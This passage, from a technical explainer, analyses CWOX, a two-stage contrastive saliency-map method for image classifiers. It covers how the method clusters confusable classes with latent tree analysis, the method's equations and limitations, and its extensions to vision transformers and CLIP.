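4. *A class that the user picks.* This is the right choice for a user who already has a question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that the user's question should always determine the foil, which can also be a group, as in "why husky and not other dogs?". But a user who has seen only the scores would probably ask about the acoustic guitar.
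5. *The prediction of a smaller model*, another option in SCOUT. If the smaller model predicts "acoustic guitar", the result is the same as with the runner-up. If it also predicts "cello", there is no foil. Either way, the foil depends on the smaller model's mistakes and not on ResNet50's.

Researchers face the same choice when they test whether a method's heatmaps depend on the class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists studies that compare the most likely class with the least likely one, and others that compare it with a random one. Such pairs can expose a method that ignores the class completely, but they are a weak test of how it handles close rivals such as the violin, which a random draw from the other 999 ImageNet classes would almost never produce.

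CWOX divides all the top classes into clusters, contrasts the clusters with one another, and then contrasts the classes inside each cluster. For the cello photograph, the clusters are {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}, so CWOX contrasts "cello" with "violin" even though "violin" ranked fourth.

### Counting labels that occur together

Xie and colleagues explain the idea with rabbits and hares. A person who can't tell them apart hesitates over photographs of either animal. A classifier that confuses them gives both labels a high probability, whichever animal is in the photograph. If two classes often appear together among the classifier's top predictions, it probably confuses them, and checking this doesn't require heatmaps.

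The procedure starts by running the classifier on many images, normally its training images, and listing the top classes for each. Each list becomes a short document whose words are class names. The cello photograph would give a document of five words. The procedure doesn't use the correct labels, so the documents reflect only the classifier's predictions.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, and the classifier lists class A for 40 of them and class B for 50. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about $1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 = 2$ images. If they actually coincide in 30, that is fifteen times as many as chance would produce, and a sign of confusion. The usual measure of such a link is the *mutual information*

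$$I=\sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\,\log\frac{p_{ab}}{p_a\,p_b}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the classifier lists A for an image and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the same for B, $p_{ab}$ is the share of images with that combination, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares for each label taken alone. The mutual information is zero for two coincidences and about 0.08 for 30.

### How the tree groups the labels

Xie and colleagues group the labels with hierarchical latent tree analysis (HLTA). Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed this method to find topics in collections of text (*Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection*, 2016). Nevin Zhang and Leonard Poon worked on both papers.

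A *latent variable* is an unobserved factor that would explain a pattern in the data. Chen and colleagues compare it to analytical skill, which would explain why some students do well in several subjects at once. In the invented example, the latent variable could be the presence of a certain kind of object, and A and B would be related only because they share this cause. Suppose about 67 of the 1,000 images contain the object, and for those images the classifier lists A 60% of the time and B 75% of the time, independently of each other. A then appears in 40 images, B in 50, and both in 30, as in the counts above.

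A latent tree model extends this to all the labels. The labels are the leaves of the tree, and the latent variables are the branching points. In HLTA, every variable is either on or off, and depends directly only on its parent, the variable just above it. The probability of any combination of values is therefore a product with one factor for each variable:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n,Z_1,\dots,Z_m)=\prod_{Y}P(Y\mid \mathrm{pa}(Y))$$

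Here the $X$s are labels, the $Z$s are latent variables, $Y$ ranges over both, and $\mathrm{pa}(Y)$ is the parent of $Y$. The variable at the top has no parent, so its factor is its unconditional probability.

Many trees could describe the same documents, and a tree with more latent variables can always fit them at least as well. HLTA compares trees with the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity:

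$$\mathrm{BIC}(m\mid D)=\log P(D\mid m,\theta^*)-\frac{d}{2}\log|D|$$

The first term measures how probable the documents $D$ are under model $m$ with its best parameters $\theta^*$. In the second term, $d$ is the number of free parameters and $|D|$ is the number of documents. Splitting one latent variable's labels between two latent variables adds two parameters. With 1,000 documents, the added parameters lower the BIC by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 points, so the split improves the BIC only if it raises the first term by more than that.

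Trying every possible tree is out of the question. Zhang and Poon (2016), in *Latent Tree Analysis*, describe an algorithm, EAST, that searches for the tree with the highest BIC, but Chen and colleagues report that it can handle only dozens of observed variables. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. HLTA builds the tree greedily instead, making one choice at a time:

1. It starts a group with the two labels that have the highest mutual information and adds the label most closely linked to either of them.
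2. It takes the next closest label and compares a model that has one latent variable for the whole group with a model that has two. Unless the second model's BIC is more than 3 points higher, the label joins the group.
3. If the second model is better by more than that, the group is finished. The new label stays out, and the member most closely linked to it leaves as well. A group also closes when it reaches a maximum size, which Chen and colleagues set at 15.
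4. It sets the finished group aside and starts again with the remaining labels.
5. Once every label has a group, it works out which latent variables are probably on for each document. It then treats these variables as if they were words and groups them in the same way, which gives the next level of the tree.

Chen and colleagues ran HLTA on 300,000 newspaper articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The run took about seven hours on a desktop computer, so 1,000 classes should be manageable.

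In the tree for ResNet50, the latent variables at the lowest level, level 1, join hare with wood rabbit, violin with cello, and banjo with the two guitars. A level-2 variable then joins the two instrument groups.

To explain a new photograph, CWOX keeps only the part of the tree that leads to the photograph's top classes and cuts it at level 1. Two classes are in the same cluster only if they share a level-1 variable. Cutting at level 2 would put all five classes from the cello photograph in one cluster, reducing the two-stage explanation to a one-stage contrast. Level 1 is a reasonable choice, but Xie and colleagues don't compare it with other levels, so there is no direct evidence for it.

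The tree is the only part of CWOX that describes the classifier's behaviour over many images. Building it takes one long computation per classifier, and ResNet50 and GoogLeNet have separate trees. The drawback is that the clusters are fixed before the user supplies a photograph. If the photograph shows a violin next to a cello and the classifier recognises both correctly, the two labels still share a cluster.

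The choice of images also matters, because networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on than about new ones. If a document includes only enough classes to pass a total probability of 0.95, an image that gets 0.97 for one class produces a one-word document, which contains no information about confusion. A tree built from training images may therefore miss some of the confusions that users meet in new photographs. Xie and colleagues' procedure would also work with images the network hasn't seen, but a set of such images is usually much smaller.

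### The mouse and the keyboard

Xie and colleagues describe the classes in a confusion cluster as competing labels for the same object. This description fits the cello and the violin, as well as the screwdriver and the syringe. The screwdriver and the syringe are close together in the tree because they look alike, but they are far apart in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning that provides ImageNet's class hierarchy.

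The computer mouse and the keyboard share a level-1 variable in ResNet50's tree because they appear in the same photographs, although people wouldn't normally mistake one for the other. Xie and colleagues treat them as one composite object, "mouse+computer-keyboard", for which both labels compete. Their supplement gives further examples: a desk and a desktop computer, a street sign and a traffic light, and a drumstick and a drum.

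In his slides, Nevin Zhang argues that the tree should separate labels for the same object from labels for different objects. Labels for the same object appear together whenever that object is present. Labels for different objects appear together only when both objects are present, which happens less often. This argument works for a cello and a guitar, but not for objects that people nearly always photograph together. The 30 coincidences in the invented example could come from 30 ambiguous instruments or from 30 ordinary desks, and the tree does not show which.

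Treating a mouse and keyboard as one composite object keeps the wording of the definition but not its meaning. It is more accurate to say that the classes in a cluster often compete for the same photograph. At most one of "cello" and "violin" is the right name for a single instrument, whereas "mouse" and "keyboard" are both right for a photograph that shows both, and neither names the pair. These two classes compete only because ImageNet allows one label per photograph and softmax forces the classifier to divide its probability between them. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* cites the same kind of training, which had not taught the network to give an image several labels, as one reason why LRP produced identical maps for the zebra and the elephant.

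In Xie and colleagues' example, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for "mouse" and "keyboard" are very similar, but the contrastive heatmaps still separate the two objects. Xie and colleagues say that the first stage locates the object and the second shows what distinguishes the candidate classes, but here the second stage locates the objects. A user who sees two classes in one cluster therefore can't conclude that the classifier is unsure what something is, because it may have recognised two things. To find out, the user has to look at the heatmaps and know what a mouse and a keyboard look like.

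### Classes that belong in two clusters

A more serious problem is that each label in the tree is attached to only one latent variable, so it can belong to only one cluster. Chen and colleagues discuss this limitation for text. The word "network" belongs with "neural", with "Bayesian" and with "social", but a tree built from single words can put it in only one branch. They get around this by treating phrases such as "social network" as separate words. Image classes have no obvious equivalent, because the classifier has a single output for each one.

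The photograph that ResNet50 labels "hoopskirt", for example, has the correct label "gown", which ResNet50 ranks second, ahead of "groom" and "lakeside". The explanation's tree clusters gown with groom, which appears beside gowns in photographs, rather than with hoopskirt, which looks more like a gown. It leaves hoopskirt and lakeside each on their own.

The most useful comparison for understanding this mistake is between "hoopskirt", which ResNet50 chose, and "gown", but no heatmap in the explanation contrasts those two classes alone. The first stage contrasts "hoopskirt" with "gown", "groom" and "lakeside" together, and the second contrasts "gown" with "groom". The heatmaps still improve on the three nearly identical Grad-CAM maps, because they highlight the large skirt for "hoopskirt", the woman's body for "gown" and the man's face for "groom".

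Clusters learned from typical images are also least reliable for unusual mistakes, which are often the ones that most need an explanation. In the case of the padlock photograph, magnetic compass and stopwatch form one cluster, while necklace, whistle and wall clock each stand alone. All five classes are wrong, and Xie and colleagues trace them to different parts of the picture. For example, the two keys next to the padlock look like the hands of a clock. The tree shows which confusions are common, and this combination is probably rare.

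### Other ways to group classes

The most direct alternative is to group two classes when their saliency maps for the photograph overlap. Xie and colleagues considered this first and rejected it because they could not find an overlap threshold that suited all cases. They give no figures for the thresholds they tried.

Unlike the tree, overlap has the advantage of depending on the photograph in question. It could separate a violin from a cello standing next to it. It would probably put hoopskirt, gown and groom together, since their maps nearly coincide, and so bring the two dresses into direct comparison. But it would still join the mouse and the keyboard in Xie and colleagues' example, and its results would depend on the base explainer. For example, LRP would have put the zebra and the elephant in one cluster. HLTA also needs thresholds, such as the 3 points of BIC and the maximum group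 size, but these apply to the whole tree and don't have to suit each photograph.

CASE picks its foils from a confusion matrix, which is simpler to compute than a tree but needs correct labels and includes only the top prediction. For the screwdriver that GoogLeNet almost labelled a syringe, the matrix records only a correct answer, while a document of top classes also records the near miss. The matrix is also based on fewer cases. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so if the network gets a class right 80% of the time, there are only ten mistakes from which to choose three foils.

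A confusion matrix gives each class its own list of classes it is confused with. Gown's list could include both hoopskirt and groom without affecting groom's list. Such lists suit overlapping confusions better than a tree does, but they are less suited to a two-stage explanation, which needs separate groups to contrast in the first stage. CASE also uses the same foils for a class in every image, including foils with almost no probability in that image, whereas CWOX compares only the top classes for the image being explained.

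WordNet groups need no computation and have names that people understand, such as "dog" or "vehicle". Elisha and colleagues use such groups to evaluate explanations. But the groups are the same for every classifier, so they can't show that a particular network confuses screwdrivers with syringes. They are better for answering people's questions about a photograph than for finding a network's weaknesses.

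Many other methods could cluster words that occur together, but Xie and colleagues leave evaluating them to future work. One simple method would link each class to the few classes with which it has the highest mutual information. Without a comparison between the latent tree and simpler methods like this, it is unclear whether the tree is worth its complexity.

### Is the tree brittle?

Williamson and colleagues claim that learned clusters could make CWOX brittle. They offer no experiment to support this, and they concede that CASE also assumes "stable and non-overlapping class relationships", but the worry is reasonable because HLTA builds groups greedily, so a group can depend on which candidate comes next. In an example from Chen and colleagues, HLTA adds "moon" to the group "nasa, space, shuttle, mission", then tries "lunar". The test fails, and both words are left out of the group. Without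 "lunar" in the vocabulary, "moon" could have stayed. Similarly, a class could change clusters when another class is added to the classifier, or when a different sample of images changes the result of a comparison that was close to the threshold.

No one seems to have tested how stable CWOX's clusters are. Chen and colleagues judge their trees by how well they predict new documents, but two trees can predict about equally well and still group some labels differently. Xie and colleagues got good results with separate trees for ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, which suggests that the clusters are at least usable. But their automated tests compare each class only with the others in its own cluster. If the tree separates two classes that the classifier confuses, as it did with hoopskirt and gown, the tests leave out that comparison and the score doesn't fall.

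Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by building several trees from different samples of images and counting how often two top classes that share a cluster in one tree are apart in another. They could then check how much the heatmaps change, since a change of cluster matters only if it affects what the user sees. CASE's results barely changed when Williamson and colleagues varied the number of foils from one to ten, which is a small reason for optimism. But CASE averages the gradients of its foils, which reduces the effect of any one class. In a CWOX cluster of two, each class has only one foil, and a change of cluster would replace it.

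## How the two-stage explanation is built

Once the tree of confusion clusters exists, CWOX can explain a single photograph. The photograph of a cello and a guitar illustrates each step.

### Selecting the top classes

ResNet50's five most probable classes for this photograph are cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Their probabilities add up to 0.985. Xie and colleagues allow explaining either a fixed number of classes, such as five, or as many from the top of the list as it takes for their total probability to pass a threshold, such as 0.95.

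The two rules give different explanations here. The scores for cello, acoustic guitar and banjo already add up to 0.956, so the threshold would end the list at three classes and leave out the violin. The paper's main illustration, the contrast between "cello" and "violin", depends on the rule that always lists five classes. When a prediction is confident, a threshold on the total tends to drop the low-scoring alternatives, which can be the most informative foils.

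Explaining a fixed number of classes can include some that hardly matter. For a photograph of a violin, ResNet50 assigns nearly all the probability to violin (0.62) and cello (0.37), but the explanation also covers "studio couch". The supplement by Xie and colleagues lists the couch at 0.08, which would bring the total to 1.07, so the true figure is probably 0.008.

With all five classes of the cello photograph, the tree gives two clusters, {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}.

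### Treating a cluster as a class

A base explainer makes a saliency map from the score of one class. To get a map for a whole cluster $C$, CWOX treats the cluster as a compound class with its own probability and logit:

$$p_C=\sum_{c\in C}p_c,\qquad y_C=\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{y_c}$$

The first formula adds the members' probabilities, which gives 0.860 for {cello, violin} and 0.125 for the guitar cluster. The second, known as *log-sum-exp*, agrees with the first because if a single class with the logit $y_C$ replaced cello and violin, softmax would give that class exactly 0.860 and leave every other probability unchanged. The member with the highest logit largely determines the cluster's logit. For {cello, violin}, the cluster's logit is only 0.025 higher than cello's own because violin adds so little.

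Base explainers that work from logits, such as Grad-CAM, use $y_C$, while RISE uses $p_C$.

### The two equations

Suppose the top classes $\mathcal{C}$ form $I$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_I$. Let $H_{C_i}$ be the saliency map for cluster $C_i$, and $H_{\mathcal{C}\setminus C_i}$ the map for all the other clusters taken together as one compound class. The first stage gives each cluster the heatmap

$$\hat H_{C_i}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_{C_i}-H_{\mathcal{C}\setminus C_i}\big) & \text{if } I>1\\[2pt] H_{C_i} & \text{if } I=1\end{cases}$$

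The second stage gives a heatmap to each class $c_{ij}$ in the cluster $C_i$, which has $J_i$ members:

$$\hat H_{c_{ij}}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{supp}(\hat H_{C_i})\times\mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_{c_{ij}}-H_{C_i\setminus c_{ij}}\big) & \text{if } J_i>1\\[2pt] \mathrm{supp}(\hat H_{C_i},\varepsilon)\times H_{c_{ij}} & \text{if } J_i=1\end{cases}$$

The mask $\mathrm{supp}(\hat H_{C_i})$ equals 1 where the cluster's heatmap is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the second stage uses only pixels that favour the cluster over competing clusters.

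For the cello photograph, the first stage highlights the right side of the picture for {cello, violin} and the left side for the guitar cluster. On the right, the second stage highlights the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". Xie and colleagues find this plausible, because cellos have large bottoms and the middle of a cello's strings looks like the middle of a violin's. On the left, it highlights the lower body for "acoustic guitar", the bridge for "banjo" and the strings for "electric guitar". The user sees seven heatmaps, arranged as a tree.

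In the example of the screwdriver that might be a syringe, both classes belong to a single cluster. There is no other cluster to subtract, so the first stage shows the ordinary saliency map for the pair, and only the second stage contrasts the classes. Xie and colleagues note that the method then reduces to the one-stage contrast. The method also reduces to the one-stage contrast if every top class forms its own cluster, because the first stage then contrasts each class with all the others. The two-stage method therefore differs from the one-stage contrast only when there are at least two clusters and at least one of them has two or more members.

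A class alone in its cluster has no other class to be contrasted with in the second stage. One example is "cowboy hat" in a photograph of an electric guitar. Its second heatmap is the ordinary saliency map for "cowboy hat", restricted to the region where that class scores higher than the two guitar classes. The formula for this case has an extra term, $\varepsilon$, which the paper does not define next to the equation. It is presumably a cutoff that keeps very weak pixels out of the mask.

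### Finer maps in the second stage

Xie and colleagues run the base explainer with different settings in each stage, because telling a cello from a violin takes more detail than finding the instrument in the picture. Besides Grad-CAM and RISE, they use MWP and LIME as base explainers. They use plain MWP rather than contrastive MWP, which would contrast the classes twice. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and fits a linear model that predicts the class's score from which patches are visible.

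| Base explainer | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM or MWP on ResNet50 | layer Conv5_3 | layer Conv4_6 |
| Grad-CAM or MWP on GoogLeNet | layer Inception5b | layer Inception4e |
| RISE | 5,000 masks, mask probability 0.3 | 3,000 masks, mask probability 0.15 |
| LIME | 3,000 samples, kernel size 8 | 1,000 samples, kernel size 4 |

For Grad-CAM on ResNet50, using the earlier layer gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. For a standard-size image, each cell then covers 16 by 16 pixels instead of 32 by 32.

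An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gets worse at locating objects the earlier the layer is. They also found that in residual networks such as ResNet50, it becomes much worse at separating classes when applied to an earlier layer with a different output size, as in the step from Conv5_3 to Conv4_6. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging loses nothing, but in earlier layers it varies from cell to cell.

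The first-stage mask partly compensates for the poorer localisation by confining the second stage to the right part of the image. It can't restore a lost ability to separate classes, which matters most in the second stage. The cello and violin heatmaps suggest that Conv4_6 still holds enough information to be useful, but Xie and colleagues do not report a comparison of layers. They also list these settings only for the two-stage method, so part of the visible improvement over one-stage heatmaps could come from the finer layer rather than the clusters.

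In RISE, the mask probability is the chance that a cell of the random grid stays visible. At 0.15, about a seventh of the picture is visible at a time, so the classifier has to recognise the class from small pieces, which makes the map more precise but also noisier. In the first stage, with 5,000 masks and a probability of 0.3, each pixel is visible in about 1,500 of the darkened pictures, compared with about 450 in the second stage, with 3,000 masks and a probability of 0.15. If the scores vary equally in both stages, the random error is about 1.8 times as large in the second, and subtracting one map from another adds the errors of both.

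### Why one stage falls short

Xie and colleagues use examples to argue for two stages. When CWOX contrasts each class with all the other top classes at once, the heatmaps for the three guitar-like classes still don't show what distinguishes them. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, uses the log-sum-exp formula to explain why. It relies on the same identity as the weighted contrast of Wang and Wang.

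Differentiating the logit of a group of classes gives

$$\nabla y_C=\sum_{c\in C}\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_{s\in C}e^{y_s}}\,\nabla y_c=\sum_{c\in C}\frac{p_c}{p_C}\,\nabla y_c$$

The group's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Grad-CAM computes its map from averaged gradients, and every step before the final ReLU is linear. So if $L^c$ is the Grad-CAM map of class $c$ before that ReLU, the map of the group is the same weighted average:

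$$L^C=\sum_{c\in C}\frac{p_c}{p_C}\,L^c$$

In a one-stage contrast, the foil for "cello" is a group of four classes with a total probability of 0.146. Violin contributes 0.021 of that, or about 14%, and the other 86% comes from the instrument on the left. For "acoustic guitar", the foil has a total probability of 0.904, and cello contributes 0.839 of that, or about 93%. The table shows where each class's foil comes from.

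| Class | Share of the one-stage foil from its own cluster | Share from the other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 14% | 86% |
| Acoustic guitar | 5% | 95% |
| Banjo | 9% | 91% |
| Violin | 87% | 13% |
| Electric guitar | 12% | 88% |

For four of the five classes, subtracting the foil mostly removes evidence for the other instrument. The class's own map probably had little of that evidence, since the two instruments are in different places, so the subtraction changes little. The exception is "violin", whose closest rival, "cello", is also the most probable class in the picture, so a one-stage contrast already compares it mainly with "cello". One stage is therefore not enough when the labels of another object have more probability than a class's close rivals.

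Two invented pixels show the effect on a heatmap. The first is on the cello's neck and has a value of 0.9 in the maps for both "cello" and "violin". The second is at the bottom of the body, with 0.9 for "cello" and 0.3 for "violin". Neither supports the guitars or the banjo. A one-stage contrast for "cello" gives the two pixels 0.77 and 0.86, which a reader could hardly tell apart by colour, while the contrast inside the cluster gives them 0 and 0.6.

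Under the same identity, each stage explains the odds of a fact against a foil, because the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The first stage explains why {cello, violin} is about 7 times as probable as the guitar cluster (0.860 to 0.125), and the second explains why "cello" is 40 times as probable as "violin" (0.839 to 0.021). A one-stage contrast explains odds of about 6 to 1 for "cello" against everything else, which combines both questions. Wang and Wang point out that their method can contrast a class with any subset of the others. Applied inside a cluster, it would give the same result as the second stage with Grad-CAM, apart from the mask and the treatment of negative values.

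### When the derivation holds

The percentages are exact for Grad-CAM only if all the maps come from logits and from the same layer, the maps are not rescaled separately before the subtraction, and negative values are kept until after it. Standard Grad-CAM does not meet the last condition because its final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Wang and Wang leave out that ReLU because they treat negative areas as part of the contrast. Ordinary heatmaps, however, locate objects less well without it. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it from Grad-CAM, the share of ImageNet photographs in which the method failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

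Keeping the ReLU makes the one-stage problem worse. For example, a cell on the right-hand instrument might have a value of 0.9 for "violin" and $-0.3$ for each of the three classes on the left. The weighted average over the foil for "cello" is then about $-0.13$, which the ReLU sets to zero. As a result, the violin has no influence on the contrast in that cell, even though the cell strongly supports "violin".

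RISE instead averages scores over partly darkened copies of the photograph. A cluster's score is the sum of its members' probabilities, so its map is the sum of their maps. Probable classes still dominate the foil, but their shares depend on their probabilities in the darkened copies rather than in the whole photograph. For example, the guitar may become the top class when a mask hides the cello.

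The equations don't specify how to scale the two maps. If the darkened pictures roughly keep the original proportions, "cello" will score far higher than "violin" almost everywhere on the right-hand instrument, and subtracting the raw cello map from the raw violin map would leave a blank map. In his slides, Nevin Zhang writes the contrast as normalize(H1 – H2), but scaling after the subtraction would not help, because a blank map stays blank at any scale. A usable violin heatmap seems to require rescaling each map before the subtraction, and the choice of scale then affects which pixels remain.

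RISE also fits poorly with Xie and colleagues' decision to avoid contrasting the classes twice, because its maps explain probabilities, which already reflect the other classes. The difference between two RISE maps still has a clear meaning. Before any rescaling, it shows how far one class's average probability exceeds the other's when a given pixel is visible.

### Does the first stage find objects?

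Xie and colleagues see CWOX as joining two lines of research, with a first stage that locates an object and a second that separates similar classes. The cello photograph fits this description well, but the mouse and the keyboard do not, and two misclassified photographs show further exceptions.

ResNet50's top five classes for the padlock photograph are all wrong. Magnetic compass (0.114) and stopwatch (0.089) share a cluster, while necklace, whistle and wall clock each have their own. According to Zhang's slides, the first stage marks the chain for "necklace", part of the ring for the compass and stopwatch, and the two keys for "wall clock". Zhang attributes "whistle" to the lock's similar appearance. The first stage therefore links different parts of the padlock and its attachments to different wrong classes.

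Xie and colleagues report that the second stage then highlights a place where one would expect a compass to have a hanging ring, and another where a stopwatch would have a button. In a one-stage contrast, "stopwatch" would make up only 21% of the foil for "magnetic compass".

Adding up the probabilities in each cluster also changes the ranking. "Necklace" is ResNet50's top class, but the cluster with the highest total, 0.203, contains compass and stopwatch, both round instruments with a dial. A user who saw only the class scores could easily miss this.

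The explanation is far from complete. The five classes account for only 53% of the probability, and no heatmap shows why ResNet50 did not predict "padlock". Xie and colleagues' readings of the heatmaps are also guesses about what the network responded to. The keys resemble clock hands, but the heatmap shows only that their location matters. One could test whether the resemblance matters by turning the keys to a different angle and checking whether the probability of "wall clock" changes.

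The roles of the two stages are nearly reversed in a photograph of a couple by a lake, which ResNet50 labels "hoopskirt". The first stage marks the couple for the cluster {gown, groom}, and the second separates the woman from the man, so the second stage is locating objects, which the first stage was meant to do.

The two classes that name the dress, "hoopskirt" and "gown", are compared only in the first stage. There, the foil for "hoopskirt" is 49% "gown" (0.22), 31% "groom" (0.14) and 20% "lakeside" (0.09), so about half of the comparison concerns the man and the lake.

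It is safer to describe the stages by the probabilities they explain. The first stage shows what favours one cluster over the others, and the second shows what favours one class over the rest of its cluster. Whether those differences correspond to objects, parts or details depends on the photograph and the tree. The broader description holds when the classes in each cluster name the same thing and different clusters refer to separate things.

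### Evidence that drops out

Subtraction removes evidence that supports the fact and the foil equally, but the first stage of a two-stage explanation still shows some of it. For example, the cello's neck may support "cello" and "violin" equally and so disappear from both second-stage heatmaps, but it remains in the first-stage heatmap for the cluster. This is an advantage over showing only the contrasts between classes.

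Evidence that supports every cluster equally is lost. For example, if the instruments were photographed at a concert, the curtain behind them might raise the scores of all five classes. The first stage would cancel this effect, and neither stage would show that ResNet50 was relying on the background. The same could happen to the padlock's metallic surface, which might support all five wrong classes. With only one cluster, the first stage shows an ordinary saliency map, so this evidence is not lost. With several, an ordinary map for all the top classes together would fill the gap. CWOX does not include one, although log-sum-exp already supplies the logit for it.

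The mask causes a different kind of loss, because it can delete pixels that help distinguish the two classes. Suppose the cello photograph includes a chair. Cellists sit and violinists often stand, so the chair might count 0.5 for "cello" and 0.1 for "violin". Guitarists also sit, so it might count 0.6 for each class in the guitar cluster. The chair favours "cello" over "violin" by 0.4, more than many pixels on the instrument itself do. But it slightly favours the guitar cluster in the first stage, so the mask deletes it from the second.

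Xie and colleagues apply this mask so that the second stage considers only evidence that supports the cluster. The mask removes distractions for a user who wants to know which part of the instrument matters, but it would mislead someone checking whether the network relies on chairs. It also makes the second stage depend on small values in the first. The mask keeps a pixel with a tiny positive difference at full strength and removes one with a tiny negative difference, so noise near zero can determine what the user sees.

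### Use on vision transformers

Xie and colleagues tested CWOX on convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the photograph into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called an embedding, and mixes information between patches at any distance. An embedding near the output may therefore no longer describe the patch it started from, which is a problem for Grad-CAM. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* extended weighted contrast to a transformer by assuming that a late layer's outputs still match the patches, and reported that the approach worked.

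Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-CX*, developed a base explainer for these networks. Most earlier methods for transformers read importance from the weights with which the network combines patches. ViT-CX measures how the patch embeddings affect the output, and Zhang's slides set out the steps:

1. It arranges the patch embeddings from the last layer as a stack of small maps, one for each position in the embedding, and scales each map to run from 0 to 1.
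2. It uses each map as a mask, multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the network on the result.
3. It corrects the score for the effect of the darkened region.
4. It adds up the masks, giving more weight to those with higher corrected scores, and adjusts for the fact that some pixels are visible in more masks than others.

The procedure resembles RISE, but the masks come from the network's representation of the photograph instead of a random grid. The third step includes a correction because a mask that hides a goldfish leaves a dark, goldfish-shaped hole, which the network can recognise. In Zhang's example, the score for "goldfish" is 0.973 without the correction and 0.012 with it. RISE needs this correction less because its random grid is less likely to trace an object's outline.

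CWOX needs only a saliency map for a class or group of classes from its base explainer, so ViT-CX can replace Grad-CAM. Zhang presented this combination in a 2024 talk, using the ViT-B transformer. He concluded that CWOX showed the relative evidence for classes in one cluster better than separate ViT-CX maps did. He supported this with example images but no scores, so the result shows that the combination is possible but gives little evidence of how well it works in general.

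In one example, which apparently uses the same cello photograph, ViT-B gives cello 0.973, acoustic guitar 0.013, violin 0.006, banjo 0.002 and harp 0.001. With a threshold of 0.95, only "cello" would be included, leaving no classes to contrast. A user might still want to know why the answer was not "violin", but the argument that a one-class explanation leaves out much of the output is weak here. If newer classifiers are usually this confident, CWOX will be useful mainly for their mistakes and for ambiguous photographs.

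### Vision-language models

CWOX is part of Weiyan Xie's doctoral thesis, *Understanding What Deep Vision and Multimodal Models Depend on* (Xie, 2026), which he was due to defend at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in August 2026. The abstract presents CWOX alongside ViT-CX as a way to find out what classifiers rely on. It describes CWOX as showing the evidence that separates a model's top predictions, and does not repeat the earlier claim about an overall understanding of the model. The thesis also covers models that combine images with text, but with other methods. One changes how such a model is fine-tuned for classification, and another lets a multi-agent system request sharper views of parts of a long document.

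No published work seems to apply CWOX to a vision-language model. CLIP, a widely used model of this type, scores how well a caption such as "a photo of a cello" fits a picture. For a fixed list of captions, softmax can turn those scores into probabilities, and both of CWOX's equations would apply unchanged. The tree is harder to adapt because CLIP's users choose their own list of classes, and each new list would need new predictions and a new tree. A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes.

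The closest recent evidence on the risk of pooling several foils comes from a study of CLIP, *Beyond Mean Foils* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It examined an explanation method that divides a picture into eight regions, hides each in turn, and picks the one whose removal lowers the target class's score the most. The study kept cases where at least half of that region lay inside the target object's bounding box and the target's score fell by more than the average fall among the other classes. It then compared the target with the single other class whose score fell the most.

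On photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, 64% to 65% of these regions failed the stricter test, meaning that hiding the region lowered the score of some other class more than the target's. On the smaller VOC collection, 41% to 42% failed. Other objects in the picture account for few of these failures, because excluding every class that annotators had marked as present lowered the failure rates by less than 1.5 percentage points. Picking a different region seldom helped, since none of the eight regions passed in more than 92% of the COCO failures.

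The test is severe because, on COCO, it compares the target with whichever of 79 other classes changes most. The largest of 79 changes can be high by chance, and CLIP may have given many of those classes a low probability for that picture. CWOX compares only a few of the top predictions and weights them by probability, so the test's failure rates don't apply to CWOX. However, its second stage can hide a strong rival in the same way whenever a cluster has three or more classes. For example, the foil for "acoustic guitar" gives banjo a weight of 82% and electric guitar 18%. A pixel could be stronger evidence for "acoustic guitar" than for that mixture, yet be stronger evidence still for "electric guitar". Contrasting each pair separately would reveal this, but would require six heatmaps for the guitar cluster instead of three.

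## Other explanations that join an overall account to a contrast

A CWOX heatmap can show that the bottom of the instrument favours "cello" over "violin", but the user has to guess what about that area matters. Several other methods also combine an overall account with a contrast, and some present the evidence as words, example pictures or numbers. They differ in what the overall account describes, what the contrast compares, and whether the contrast depends on the overall account.

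| Design | Overall part | Contrast | Does the contrast depend on the overall part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage heatmaps (CWOX) | Where one photograph supports each cluster of top classes | A class with the rest of its cluster | Yes, through the clusters and the mask |
| Weight of evidence | Why one set of classes beats the others | A smaller set with the rest of that set | Yes, each step starts from the set kept in the last one |
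| Evaluative AI | Which options are worth considering | Evidence for and against an option the user picks | Loosely, through the options on offer |
| Pertinent positives and negatives | Pixels that are enough for the predicted class | The predicted class with the nearest other class | No |
| Class concepts shown as crops | Patterns that support a class across many photographs | Any two classes | No, it repeats the procedure with new weights |
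| Concepts of two similar photographs | The most relevant concepts in one photograph | That photograph with a similar one from another class | Yes, it deletes the concepts they share |
| Minimal sets of named concepts | Concepts that are enough to keep the prediction | Concepts whose removal changes it to any other class | Yes, each kind of set determines the other |

### Ruling out classes step by step

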